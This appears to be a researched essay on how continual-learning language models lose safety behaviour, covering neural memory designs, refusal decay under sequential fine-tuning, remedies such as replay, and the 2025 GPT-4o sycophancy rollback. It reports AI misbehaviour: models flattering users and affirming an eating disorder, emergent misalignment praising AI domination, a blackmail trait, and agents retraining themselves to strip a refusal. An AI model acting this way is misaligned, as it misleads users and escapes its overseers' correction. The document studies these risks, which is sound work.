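SEAL learns through separate training runs, which would be too slow for an assistant that had to learn from every email it read. A neural memory module, a small network inside a language model, learns faster because its weights change as the model reads. These updates are part of the model's ordinary processing, so nobody has to prepare training data and the model doesn't have to write self-edits. Researchers built these modules mainly to process long texts with less computation. A system could also use them to learn on the job, but people would be unable to read what it had learned.

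### Why long texts are expensive

Most language models are transformers, networks built around a mechanism called attention. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and takes a weighted mix of their values, giving the most weight to the closest matches. In a long contract, the query for "it" in the last clause might match the key for "deposit" forty pages earlier.

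Each attention layer compares every token with all the earlier ones, so a text of N tokens requires about N²/2 comparisons per layer. That is 50 million for 10,000 tokens and 5 billion for 100,000. The model also has to keep every key and value in fast memory.

Sliding-window attention uses less compute than full attention because it looks back only a fixed number of tokens, but it loses everything before that. Recurrent networks compress the whole text into a fixed-size block of numbers, but a small block can't hold much of a long text. A neural memory module also has a fixed size, but it stores the text by training on it.

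### The update rule in Titans

The best-known design of this kind is *Titans*, by the Google researchers Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025). It combines attention over a limited window with a neural memory for older material. In one version, the model splits a text into segments. It uses each segment to query the memory and places what it retrieves in front of that segment. It then applies attention to both together and uses the result to update the memory for the next segment.

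The memory learns to return the right value for each key. If M is the memory, k a key and v the value that belongs to it, the loss is the squared difference between what the memory returns and what it should return:

loss = ‖M(k) − v‖².

The gradient of this loss gives the direction and size of the change in the memory's weights that would raise the loss fastest, so the update moves the other way. Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise", because it is large when the memory's answer is far from the true value. With g for the gradient, the full rule has two lines:

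Sₙ = μSₙ₋₁ − γg,

Mₙ = (1 − α)Mₙ₋₁ + Sₙ.

Here γ (gamma) is the step size, and μ (mu) sets the momentum, which carries part of the last update into the next one. Without momentum, the memory might record a surprising event but miss the details that follow, because the gradient can become very small after a few surprising steps. The forgetting gate, α (alpha), sets how much of the memory is erased, from nothing at zero to everything at one. The model computes new values for all three at each token.

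A memory with a single weight shows how this works. Suppose that the memory starts at 0, the key is 1, the target value is 1 and the step size is 0.25, with no momentum or forgetting. The gradient is 2 × (M × k − v) × k, so

first presentation: gradient = 2 × (0 − 1) = −2, and M = 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5;

second presentation: gradient = 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1, and M = 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75.

The surprise and the remaining error both halve with each presentation. With a forgetting gate of 0.1, the second presentation would bring the memory only to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.70.

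Behrouz and colleagues trained models with 170 million to 760 million weights. At the largest size, the version described above averaged 52.5 percent on a group of common-sense and language tests, compared with 48.6 percent for a standard transformer and 51.4 percent for the best rival that also combined attention with a recurrent network. The difference was greater on long texts. In a test of finding a single item hidden in 16,000 tokens of other text, Titans succeeded 95 percent of the time, and three recurrent models without attention always failed. On a harder test that required combining scattered facts, Titans did better than GPT-4, which was by then nearly two years old, and it worked on texts of more than 2 million tokens.

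Removing the forgetting gate from the memory module lowered its accuracy on long texts from 92.7 to 85.6 percent, probably because a memory of fixed size otherwise fills up with material that no longer matters.

These figures call for some caution. *Titans Revisited* (2025), which rebuilt the system, reports that the results were hard to reproduce because the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

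### A learned rule and learned content

Titans learns in two ways. Before release, ordinary training sets the memory's initial weights and the rule for updating them. This rule covers how the model turns text into keys and values and how it chooses the step size, momentum and forgetting for each token. In use, the rule stays the same, and the text the model reads determines what goes into the memory. In the notation used earlier, the rule and the initial weights belong to θ₀, and the changes to the memory's weights belong to Δθ.

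The distinction matters for alignment because a developer can train and test the rule but can't know what it will later write to memory. A rule that gives more weight to surprising material will store both a client's unusual but harmless invoice format and a client's unusual view that invoices needn't be accurate. Nothing in the training of Titans teaches the rule to treat these differently, because that training rewards good prediction of text, and the memory's own loss measures only how well it matches values to keys.

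### Hope, where the rule also changes

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, treats a model as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. By this account, an ordinary transformer has only the two extremes. Attention adapts to every new token, while the feed-forward layers, which hold much of the knowledge from pretraining, never change after release. The paper's model, Hope, adds speeds in between with a chain of feed-forward blocks, each of which updates after its own fixed number of tokens. One block might update every 500 tokens and another every 8,000. If new material overwrites something in a fast block, a slower one may still hold it.

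Hope also changes its learning rule as it reads. In Titans, training before release fixes how text becomes keys and values, and how the model sets the step size and forgetting. In Hope, small memory modules do these jobs, and they too train as the model reads. Only the way the model forms queries stays fixed. One document can therefore affect how strongly the model learns from the next. A developer who had tested the rule at release could not assume that the model still used the same rule after a million tokens of work.

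The largest Hope model trained from scratch, with 1.3 billion weights, averaged 58.0 percent on common-sense and language tests, compared with 56.8 for Titans and 53.4 for a transformer. After fine-tuning for the test of scattered facts, Hope still performed well at 10 million tokens. It was much weaker at exact recall. When several similar items were hidden in 16,000 tokens and the model had to find the right one, Hope succeeded 15 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the transformer.

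The researchers also converted existing Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, keeping their attention but letting their feed-forward blocks update at several speeds. The experiments on these models came closest to testing continual learning. In one, models had to learn two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in the context and translate phrases into English. A model that relied on its context window alone did far worse when it learned the languages one after the other than when it learned each separately. Adding three levels of memory removed most of that loss. A sequence of two languages is still a short test for a system meant to work for months.

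### Training on the text itself

In Titans, the memory trains on its own task, matching keys to values. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) instead has the model continue its pretraining task as it reads. The model predicts each next token, and after every 1,000 tokens it adjusts some of its weights to reduce its errors. Attention covers the last 8,000 tokens, so the model can retain anything older only in the changed weights.

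The updates change only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network's blocks. Each of these blocks has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed to preserve knowledge from pretraining. The attention layers also stay fixed, because updating them made training unstable.

Training before release prepares the model for these updates. The model updates itself as it reads each training text, as it will in use, and the training software adjusts its initial weights to improve its predictions along the way. In a small demonstration, a model without attention trained this way did almost as well as a transformer with full attention. One trained in the ordinary way and then updated in use did only slightly better than a model with no memory of earlier tokens.

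Tandon and colleagues tested models with 125 million to 3 billion weights on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. At the largest size and greatest length, their model predicted text slightly better than a transformer with full attention and processed it 2.7 times faster. A transformer with the same limited attention but no updates did much worse at that length, so the updates were evidently carrying information forward. But training was 3.4 times slower than usual on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most of the pretraining.

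Both Tandon and colleagues and *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) point out that part of the advantage over full attention was already present in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update. That part therefore did not come from learning in use. The likely reason for it is that the initial weights have to suit only the next stretch of text, because later updates will prepare the model for the rest.

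The model was also very bad at recalling details. It found a hidden passkey in 128,000 tokens only 6 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for full attention and 7 percent for limited attention without updates. The updates kept the general character of a text but lost the passkey. An older method in the same comparison, which Tandon and colleagues describe as similar in construction to Titans, succeeded 43 percent of the time at 16,000 tokens. Behrouz's group had reported 98 percent for Titans on a passkey test of that length. The lower result is a reason not to rely on the earlier figure, though it doesn't refute it, because the models and their training differed.

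Such a memory might still be useful for Patel's video editor. It could hold taste, which is hard to write down and does not depend on exact recall, while a text note could hold details that must be exact, such as a client's account number. Nobody has tested this division of work on a real job.

| Model | Fixed before release | Changes in use | Largest model tested | Longest text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
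| Titans | Initial memory, update rule, rest of the network | Weights of the memory module | 760 million weights | Over 2 million tokens |
| Hope | Initial state of each part, the way it forms queries | Memory, most of the update rule, feed-forward blocks | 1.3 billion from scratch, 8 billion converted | 10 million tokens |
| End-to-end test-time training | Initial weights, update rule, attention, most feed-forward layers | One feed-forward layer in each of the last quarter of blocks | 3 billion weights | 128,000 tokens |

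### Larger models and the cost of serving them

All these models are tiny by commercial standards. In 2026, researchers have tried to add such memories to existing models instead of training new ones. *Titan-Llama* (2026), for example, adds external neural memory modules to pretrained language models, and *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) describes another way for a model to update its weights in use. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has mentioned Titans as something Google could build into future Gemini models. Companies often keep their designs secret, so outsiders might not know if one had already built such a memory into its models.

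The same essay explains why a chatbot with millions of users is an unlikely place to start. A company saves money by processing many users' requests together with one set of weights, and it loses much of that saving if each user's copy has changed in its own way. The problem is manageable for Titans, where only the memory differs, and worse for Hope, where nearly all the weights can change. According to the essay, the first applications will probably be ones where a company can compute the weight updates offline and share them among many users. The most interesting possibility, it suggests, may be that firms pay for a model that learns on the job by training continually on their own code, documents and internal messages.

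### Whether the memory lasts

As tested, none of these models is a continual learner in the sense used here, because the changes last only as long as the text. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz and colleagues themselves classify this kind of memory as in-context learning, since what it has learned disappears with the context. The end-to-end method also resets its changed layers between documents.

The reset is optional, however. An operator could save the changed weights at the end of the day and load them the next morning. Tandon and colleagues cite work on robots in which performance improved much more without the reset than with it, so operators may have a commercial reason to leave it out.

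Saving the weights would not guarantee that a lesson lasted. Suppose that the forgetting gate removes a thousandth of the memory with each token. Then

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent

of a lesson remains after 1,000 tokens, and less than 0.01 percent after 10,000. For a worker who handles 30,000 tokens a day, keeping half of a lesson through 250 working days would require a gate below one ten-millionth per token. The real gate varies, and it could stay almost shut. But Behrouz and colleagues trained Titans on texts of 4,000 tokens, which gave the gate no practice at keeping anything for months.

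Better prediction does not prove that a model has remembered something. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 papers on test-time training and related methods, and concluded that most of the evidence concerned adaptation to a text or task at hand. Few papers tested whether a model could use a fact after the original text was gone. In their experiment, they gave three sizes of the Qwen3 model invented facts and made one update to an adapter for each. The models then assigned a higher probability to the right answers, but never produced one when asked an open question. A single update to an adapter is a weaker method than a memory with a trained rule, so Titans might do better on the same test.

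A saved memory could affect a model's behavior even if it holds no facts that the model can state. For example, a model might give fewer warnings after working with a client who disliked them, even if it can't name that client.

### What supervisors could see

The one-weight memory also shows why people can't read these updates. After two presentations of the target 1, its weight was 0.75. A single presentation of the target 1.5 would have produced the same value, since 0.25 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.75. Someone who saw only the final weight couldn't tell which had happened. In the end-to-end model with 760 million weights, 88 million change during use, and each may reflect thousands of passages.

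A supervisor could question the model, but would need to know what to ask. Deleting one lesson would also be difficult, because the same weights store other lessons. Wiping the whole memory is as easy as removing an adapter, but the system then loses everything it has learned. A firm that had spent six months teaching its assistant might be reluctant to erase its memory because of a suspicion.

The designs probably differ in how much they could disturb trained behavior. In the version of Titans described above, the memory passes most of what it retrieves to attention as extra input, and the layers that process this input don't change. Hope and the end-to-end method change the layers that do the processing. The safe layers in the end-to-end method protect some earlier knowledge, but a refusal may also depend on the layers beside them, which do change.

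No published study appears to have measured refusals or honesty in any of these three designs after long exposure to text. Most of the models had been trained only to predict text, so they had no alignment training to lose. Tandon and colleagues explicitly exclude instruction training and reinforcement learning from their study. The converted Llama models were tested on classification, translation and questions about long documents.

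The closest evidence again comes from adapters. Antonelli and colleagues found that refusals weakened in smaller models, but hardly at all in the largest ones they tested when the training used only the user's prompt. Feng, Qu and colleagues found in *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) that keeping adapter updates through a conversation made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, but that most of the increase disappeared when the updates came from harmless text. That is mildly encouraging for a system that processes invoices all year, but each conversation included only eleven updates, and an adapter has no trained rule for deciding what to store or forget.

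Such a rule could also help with alignment. Training for the end-to-end method already measures how well a model predicts after it has updated itself. In alignment training, a developer could measure refusals and honesty at the same point, and adjust the initial weights and the update rule until the model still refused and stayed honest after reading a long text. In the small demonstration without attention, this kind of preparation made a nearly useless memory useful, and values might need it just as much. The method would be hardest to apply to Hope, whose rule keeps changing. Training on texts of 128,000 tokens would also give little assurance about a memory that a firm had kept for a year.

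## Fine-tuning in sequence and the loss of safety behavior

Researchers have barely tested refusals in models that write their own updates or train as they read, but they know a good deal about ordinary fine-tuning. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples could undo a model's safety training, and that harmless examples could weaken it too, including some from Dolly, a public collection of everyday requests and answers. A deployer who only wanted to teach a model a new format could end up with one that answered requests it used to refuse. This loss of refusals and other safety behavior through later training is called safety forgetting.

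A system that learned on the job would train repeatedly on different kinds of work, so the most relevant experiments train a model on several tasks in turn and test its refusals along the way.

### Refusals after several tasks

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on four harmless datasets in sequence: everyday requests (Dolly), school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. After each stage they gave the model 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test, and a second model judged the answers. The attack success rate is the share of answers judged unsafe.

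Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 2.1 percent of the requests and Llama 3.1 8B to 3.2 percent. Averaged over the four stages, the rates were 36.7 and 44.2 percent, and a third model, Qwen3-4B, averaged 16.6 percent. Bach and colleagues put Dolly first to make the models refuse less readily, so part of the rise comes from a stage chosen for that purpose. But a deployer annoyed by needless refusals might well do the same.

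The attack success rate depended heavily on the order of the tasks. When Llama trained on a random subset of each dataset, the rate averaged 31.9 percent in the original order, 7.8 percent with medicine before mathematics, and 15.5 percent with reading comprehension second and mathematics last.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in all six possible orders, with 5,000 examples per task. The tasks were writing code, summarizing German texts and answering science questions. When tested on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, another standard set, both models complied more often than they had before fine-tuning, and much of the variation depended on which task came last. The paper also cites a two-task experiment by Ung and colleagues, in which safety declined more when task training came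 after safety training than when it came before. This fits the advantage that alignment training now has from coming last.

These results don't fit well with the toy model of value drift, which assumed that every update removes the same share of a trained disposition. The content of a model's most recent training seems to matter more than the number of tasks it has trained on. An office assistant might therefore pass a refusal test after a month of one kind of work and fail it after a week of another.

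### Whether safety goes before other abilities

Bach and colleagues also retested mathematics as training went on, which allows a rough comparison. The table shows their percentage results for ordinary fine-tuning.

| Model | Unsafe answers, average of four stages | Math score after math training | After medical training | After reading training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 67.1 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
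| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2 | 23.4 | 15.0 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 | 76.6 | 44.1 | 40.4 |

Refusals are not always the first behavior a model loses in sequential fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B had the lowest rate of unsafe answers but lost nearly half of its mathematical ability. The other two models lost some mathematical ability during the medical training and recovered most or all of it in the next stage.

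General abilities seem to hold up better than refusals. Across six training methods, Llama's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, stayed between 77.9 and 78.3 percent, while its attack success rate ranged from 18.3 to 44.2 percent.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair being a model before and after a stage of training. It counted the questions that the model answered correctly before the stage and wrongly afterwards, with a correction for lucky guesses. Forgetting was mostly low or moderate, where moderate means 10 to 20 percent of the questions. By contrast, in Bach's experiment, the share of harmful requests handled safely fell by an average of 35 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 41 for Llama 3.1 8B.

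The two studies are not strictly comparable. Harmon and colleagues looked at models as companies actually train them, usually on broad mixtures of data, while Bach and colleagues trained on one narrow dataset at a time. Still, a small model probably loses its refusals faster than its general knowledge and common sense during narrow supervised training. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that it loses refusals faster than any particular skill.

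### Why refusals are fragile

One explanation, which Qi and colleagues argued for in later work, is that alignment training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. An answer that starts with "I cannot" will usually continue as a refusal. If further training makes a different opening more likely, there may be little after that opening to stop the model from complying.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that refusals are very uniform. They gave two models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests and compared the first five words of the answers. The most common opening appeared in about 1 percent of answers to harmless requests and over 20 percent of answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information".

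They then trained a model to respond to harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or a fixed, unrelated sentence. The model learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps. It was evidently learning to produce a set phrase on cue, with little connection to what made the request harmful, and such a habit could be easy to overwrite.

If so, refusals that explain what is wrong with a particular request should last longer. Zhang and colleagues trained models on such refusals, fine-tuned them further, and compared them with models trained on stock refusals. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers before and after the further fine-tuning.

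| Model or safety dataset | Stock refusals | Explanatory answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49 → 75 | 29 → 59 |
| Mistral-7B | 24 → 87 | 11 → 70 |
| Model trained on BeaverTails | 42 → 80 | 35 → 61 |

Explanatory answers left every model safer at the end, by 16 to 19 points, but they clearly slowed the loss of safety only in the last row. Mistral's loss was about 60 points with or without them, and Qwen's was slightly larger with them. Most of the benefit for these two models came from a safer starting point, so the wording of refusals can be only part of the explanation.

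Another account treats safety as a region in the space of possible weights. According to Bach and colleagues, earlier work by Peng and colleagues found that a model's refusals survive small random changes to its weights but collapse abruptly beyond a certain distance, while its abilities decline more gradually. Researchers can estimate the region's size by changing the weights in many random directions and averaging how far below 100 percent the attack success rate stays. Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.5 on this measure before fine-tuning and 57.0 after training on 3,000 random examples from Dolly.

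A model's safety behavior could thus become easier to damage before its refusals visibly changed, and an ordinary refusal test would miss that. But the shift from refusing to complying may be more gradual across a whole test than for a single request. In the same experiment, safety declined seriously but did not collapse, with unsafe answers rising from 2.1 to 12.7 percent.

A third idea is that fine-tuning lets a model slip back toward its pretrained behavior. Ji and colleagues, whose work Bach's group builds on, call this elasticity and describe the pull of a dataset as

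pull ∝ size of the dataset × change in the model's KL divergence from it.

Pretraining uses vastly more text than alignment training, so it should have a much stronger influence on the model. Ji and colleagues also found that models with more alignment training could revert faster, and that larger models rebounded more strongly. The last finding is worrying because most of the sequential experiments used models with 4 to 8 billion weights. But Harmon and colleagues found that larger models generally forgot less knowledge, and Antonelli and colleagues found steadier refusals in the largest models they tested. It is unclear which pattern would hold for the much larger models that companies deploy.

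Bach and colleagues looked for the pull toward the pretrained weights in individual training examples. They sorted the Dolly examples by gradient, here meaning the size of the weight change each example would cause. Fine-tuning on the fifth of the examples with the largest gradients raised Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate to 18.4 percent, while fine-tuning on the fifth closest to the middle raised it to only 5.8 percent. The large-gradient examples also left the model closer to its pretrained version and further from its aligned one. But an example's gradient correlated only modestly with the direction back to the pretrained weights in the last layers (0.18 to 0.41), and not at all in the middle layers.

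The examples with the largest gradients tended to have short answers, 11.5 tokens on average, and many asked the model to classify something or answer a closed question. They were not about dangerous subjects. The aligned models preferred long answers, so a one-word target forced a large correction. This is a problem for ordinary office work, because an assistant that learns to return an accounting code for each invoice trains on this kind of answer.

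### How reinforcement learning limits forgetting

Reinforcement learning usually asks for smaller corrections, so it keeps the KL divergence from the starting model low and causes less forgetting, as *RL's Razor* found. Shenfeld and colleagues trace this to where the training answers come from. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to request x, the two losses are roughly

supervised fine-tuning: −log π(y|x), with y supplied from outside;

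reinforcement learning: −A × log π(y|x), with y written by the model.

The advantage, A, is positive for answers that score better than the model's average on that request and negative for worse ones. Supervised fine-tuning can pull the model toward an answer it would almost never have given, while reinforcement learning can only raise or lower the probability of answers the model already produces.

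Shenfeld and colleagues illustrated this with a small network that had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. Suppose that the network sees a 4 and initially gives "4" a probability of 50 percent, "6" 10 percent and various odd digits 40 percent. It could solve the task by dropping the odd digits and keeping the other two in proportion. With the updated network first in the formula, the divergence is then

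ln(1 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 0.51.

If a supervisor's labels happened to call every such image "6", the network would also be right every time, but the divergence would be

ln(1 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 2.30.

Both networks score 100 percent on the new task, but the second has moved much further from where it began and would probably forget more.

The experiments also ruled out some rival explanations. Neither the size of the weight changes nor the number of weights that changed consistently predicted forgetting. A form of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers still kept the divergence low, so the protection did not come from penalizing mistakes. The small network forgot even less when trained on the supervised labels with the lowest possible divergence than it did with reinforcement learning. A developer might therefore get much of the protection by choosing training answers close to what the model would have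 written.

It is uncertain how much this helps with safety, because *RL's Razor* did not test refusals. Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting from reinforcement learning and supervised training, but they studied finished models instead of running controlled comparisons. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* found a difference in favor of reinforcement learning.

### What retention costs

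A method that barely changes a model also has trouble teaching it anything new, as Charlie O'Neill pointed out at the September 2026 round table with Patel. He warned that models forget after hundreds of small updates. According to 张's report for Wallstreetcn, he said this happens with both supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and a teacher model corrects them. Reinforcement learning preserves more but adds little new knowledge.

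The two losses above help to explain this. A model that has never heard of a new client will not guess the client's name, so it never produces the answer that reinforcement learning would reward. But a model learning a video editor's sense of pacing can already produce many cuts and needs only to learn which are better. For on-the-job learning, this suggests using reinforcement learning for skills and keeping facts in notes.

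Distillation may be more useful for restoring lost behavior. Kevin Lu of Thinking Machines reported in *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) that training an internal assistant on new knowledge degraded behavior it had learned earlier, and that on-policy distillation recovered that behavior. This need not contradict O'Neill, because distilling from an older version to restore a behavior is a different task from adding knowledge over hundreds of updates.

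Beren Millidge told the round table that a model trained indefinitely from the same base eventually stops improving, which is why companies go back and train new ones. An essay published by Baseten argues that updating a model gets harder the more it knows, because each update can disturb something unrelated, whereas a model that handled only insurance claims could update freely. That may be true of the model's knowledge, but it would still need to be honest with claimants, and its narrower training would not protect that honesty.

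### Narrow training that changes broad values

Safety forgetting usually means that a model stops doing something it was trained to do, whereas emergent misalignment means that it develops new bad tendencies. In the best-known example of emergent misalignment, from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 pieces of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious advice and praised AI domination in conversations unrelated to code. It did so in about 20 percent of its answers to a chosen set of questions. This didn't happen when the training requests gave a security class as the reason for the flawed code.

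The control matters for deployers because the code was equally unsafe in both cases, so the difference seems to have come from what the training implied about the model's intentions. A sales agent that learns from thousands of misleading pitches might be at risk of the same broad change, while one that learns from invoices probably isn't. Training can also do damage when nobody has asked for it. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, reports that agents retraining their own underlying models removed a refusal the models had learned.

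### Limiting the change or choosing the examples

Bach and colleagues compared several remedies that need no safety data. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench, in percent, averaged over the four stages.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Penalty on KL divergence from the aligned model | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
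| Penalty on changing important weights | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| Each task's changes at right angles to earlier ones | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Random subset of the examples | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| Only examples with moderate gradients | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

The KL penalty did almost nothing to preserve safety behavior, which is surprising given *RL's Razor*. But the penalty needed no safety data, so it presumably kept the model close to its aligned version only on the tasks it was being trained on. A model can stay close on those tasks and still change its answers to harmful requests. Penalizing changes to important weights did little for Llama, perhaps because refusals depend on different weights than the earlier tasks do.

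O-LoRA, which keeps each task's weight changes at right angles to earlier ones, helped all three models, but it could weaken other abilities. Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.4 percent in mathematics after O-LoRA, compared with 64.5 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

Filtering out the examples with extreme gradients gave the lowest rates and often preserved other skills. Qwen3-4B kept 61.8 percent in mathematics with the filter, compared with 40.4 percent without it. Training took about 51 percent longer with the filter. Some of the benefit comes from training on less data, since a random subset gave nearly half of the improvement on Llama. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients made the models even safer but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

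This filter selects examples by how strongly they would change the model. Filters that instead remove examples that look bad often fail. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini, including blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the training answers removed the trait, but dropping the same prompts did not. A deployer who screened a year's work for obviously bad conduct could therefore still pass on a tendency that no single example displayed.

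Researchers have also tried updating only a tiny part of the network. A sparse memory layer holds a large table of entries, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts by changing only the entries that the model used much more for those facts than for ordinary text. Its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 11 percent, compared with 71 percent when they trained an adapter and 89 percent when they trained all the weights.

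Ren (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, went further and set fewer than 0.05 percent of a model's weights to zero, leaving the rest unchanged. With reinforcement learning, this matched full fine-tuning on the new task and kept accuracy on earlier tasks near its original level, while other methods lost up to 5.4 points. Both results concern knowledge and skills, and it is unclear whether refusals would survive equally well. Even a very small change could remove a refusal if it fell on the weights involved.

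### Replaying safe behavior

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes examples of safe behavior into each round of training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separated two ways of doing this. They kept 500 stored requests, 350 harmful and 150 harmless, and added them to the 5,000 examples for each task. The loss was

loss = task error + β × error on the stored safe answers + α × distance from the starting model's outputs.

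The β term alone trains the model to give the stored answers, while the α term alone trains it to match the probabilities the starting model assigned, which is a form of distillation. This second method applies the restraint to harmful requests, which the KL penalty in Bach's experiment probably did not do.

On Mistral-7B, the stored answers lowered the attack success rate by an average of 51.1 points compared with the starting model, so the starting model must have complied with more than half of the harmful requests. But the refusal rate for harmless requests that sounded dangerous also rose, by 53.4 points on a difficult test. Distillation lowered attack success by only 5.4 points and raised these needless refusals by 5.1. The contrast was the same on Llama-3-8B. Distillation is therefore the better choice for a developer who is satisfied with the starting model, but a poor one if that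 model was already unsafe.

Replay also seems to work when other remedies work poorly. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) compared methods on one task at a time and found that a replay method that includes distillation best balanced safety and usefulness, even when the training data contained many harmful examples. *SafeAnchor* (2026) combines replay with limits on which directions the weights can move. After training on three subjects in turn with this method, Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused 78.4 percent of harmful requests when researchers added text designed to defeat its refusals, compared with 31.2 percent after ordinary adapter training and 49.3 percent after training that only interleaved safety examples.

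After replay, testing a model's answers was a more informative check on its refusals than looking at its internal activity. Earlier research had traced much of refusal to a single direction in that activity, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found this direction to be an unreliable guide after replay. The models trained on stored answers complied less often than the distilled ones even though the direction had rotated further in them, and Llama mostly kept refusing when the researchers removed the direction.

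Replay made up only about 9 percent of the training examples, close to the one update in ten in the toy model. A disposition restored that often in the toy model settled near 10 percent of its original strength, but refusals in this experiment ended up stronger than at the start. Refusals are evidently easy to restore as well as to lose, which fits the finding that models can learn a stock refusal within about 100 steps. But the rise in needless refusals suggests that the model partly learned to turn down anything that sounded dangerous. Replay would be harder to apply to a trait such as honesty with clients, because a few hundred stored answers could cover only a small part of the situations where honesty matters.

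## The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic

In most of the fine-tuning experiments, models lost safety behavior when trained on harmless material. A training signal can also reward bad behavior directly. This seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new version was markedly sycophantic. It told users what pleased them rather than what was true or good for them.

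### Five days in April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts. In the first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2 and gives the sequence of events:

- *Thursday, April 24.* OpenAI began releasing the update and finished the next day.
- *Sunday, April 27.* After two days of monitoring, staff concluded that the model was behaving badly. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation.
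- *Monday, April 28.* OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that it endorsed harmful and delusional statements. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, and one praised "the clean burn of hunger".

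The update combined several changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because the changes were combined, the incident can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs reward alone. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, said the company had never used such a reward before and called thumbs-up data risky.

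Before release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. The results of the company's standard tests looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI released the update based on these results and later called that decision wrong.

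The A/B test was a weak check for sycophancy because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also supplied the new reward signal. A model that had learned to win approval would therefore do well on the test.

### Why approval rewards agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give two reasons why people might prefer an answer that agrees with a false belief. The answer may feel more supportive, or the rater may hold the same belief. They suspect, but have not tested, that the second effect is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as is the case with thumbs ratings.

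They also derive when training on a reward makes agreement more common. In an idealized version of RLHF, the trained model's probability for an answer y is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(βr(y)),

where π₀ is the model before training, r is the reward and β sets how strongly training pursues it. When β is small, agreement with a false belief increases if

average reward of agreeing answers > average reward of correcting answers.

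To see how often this happens, the researchers took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had public reward models, which are trained on human preferences, score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

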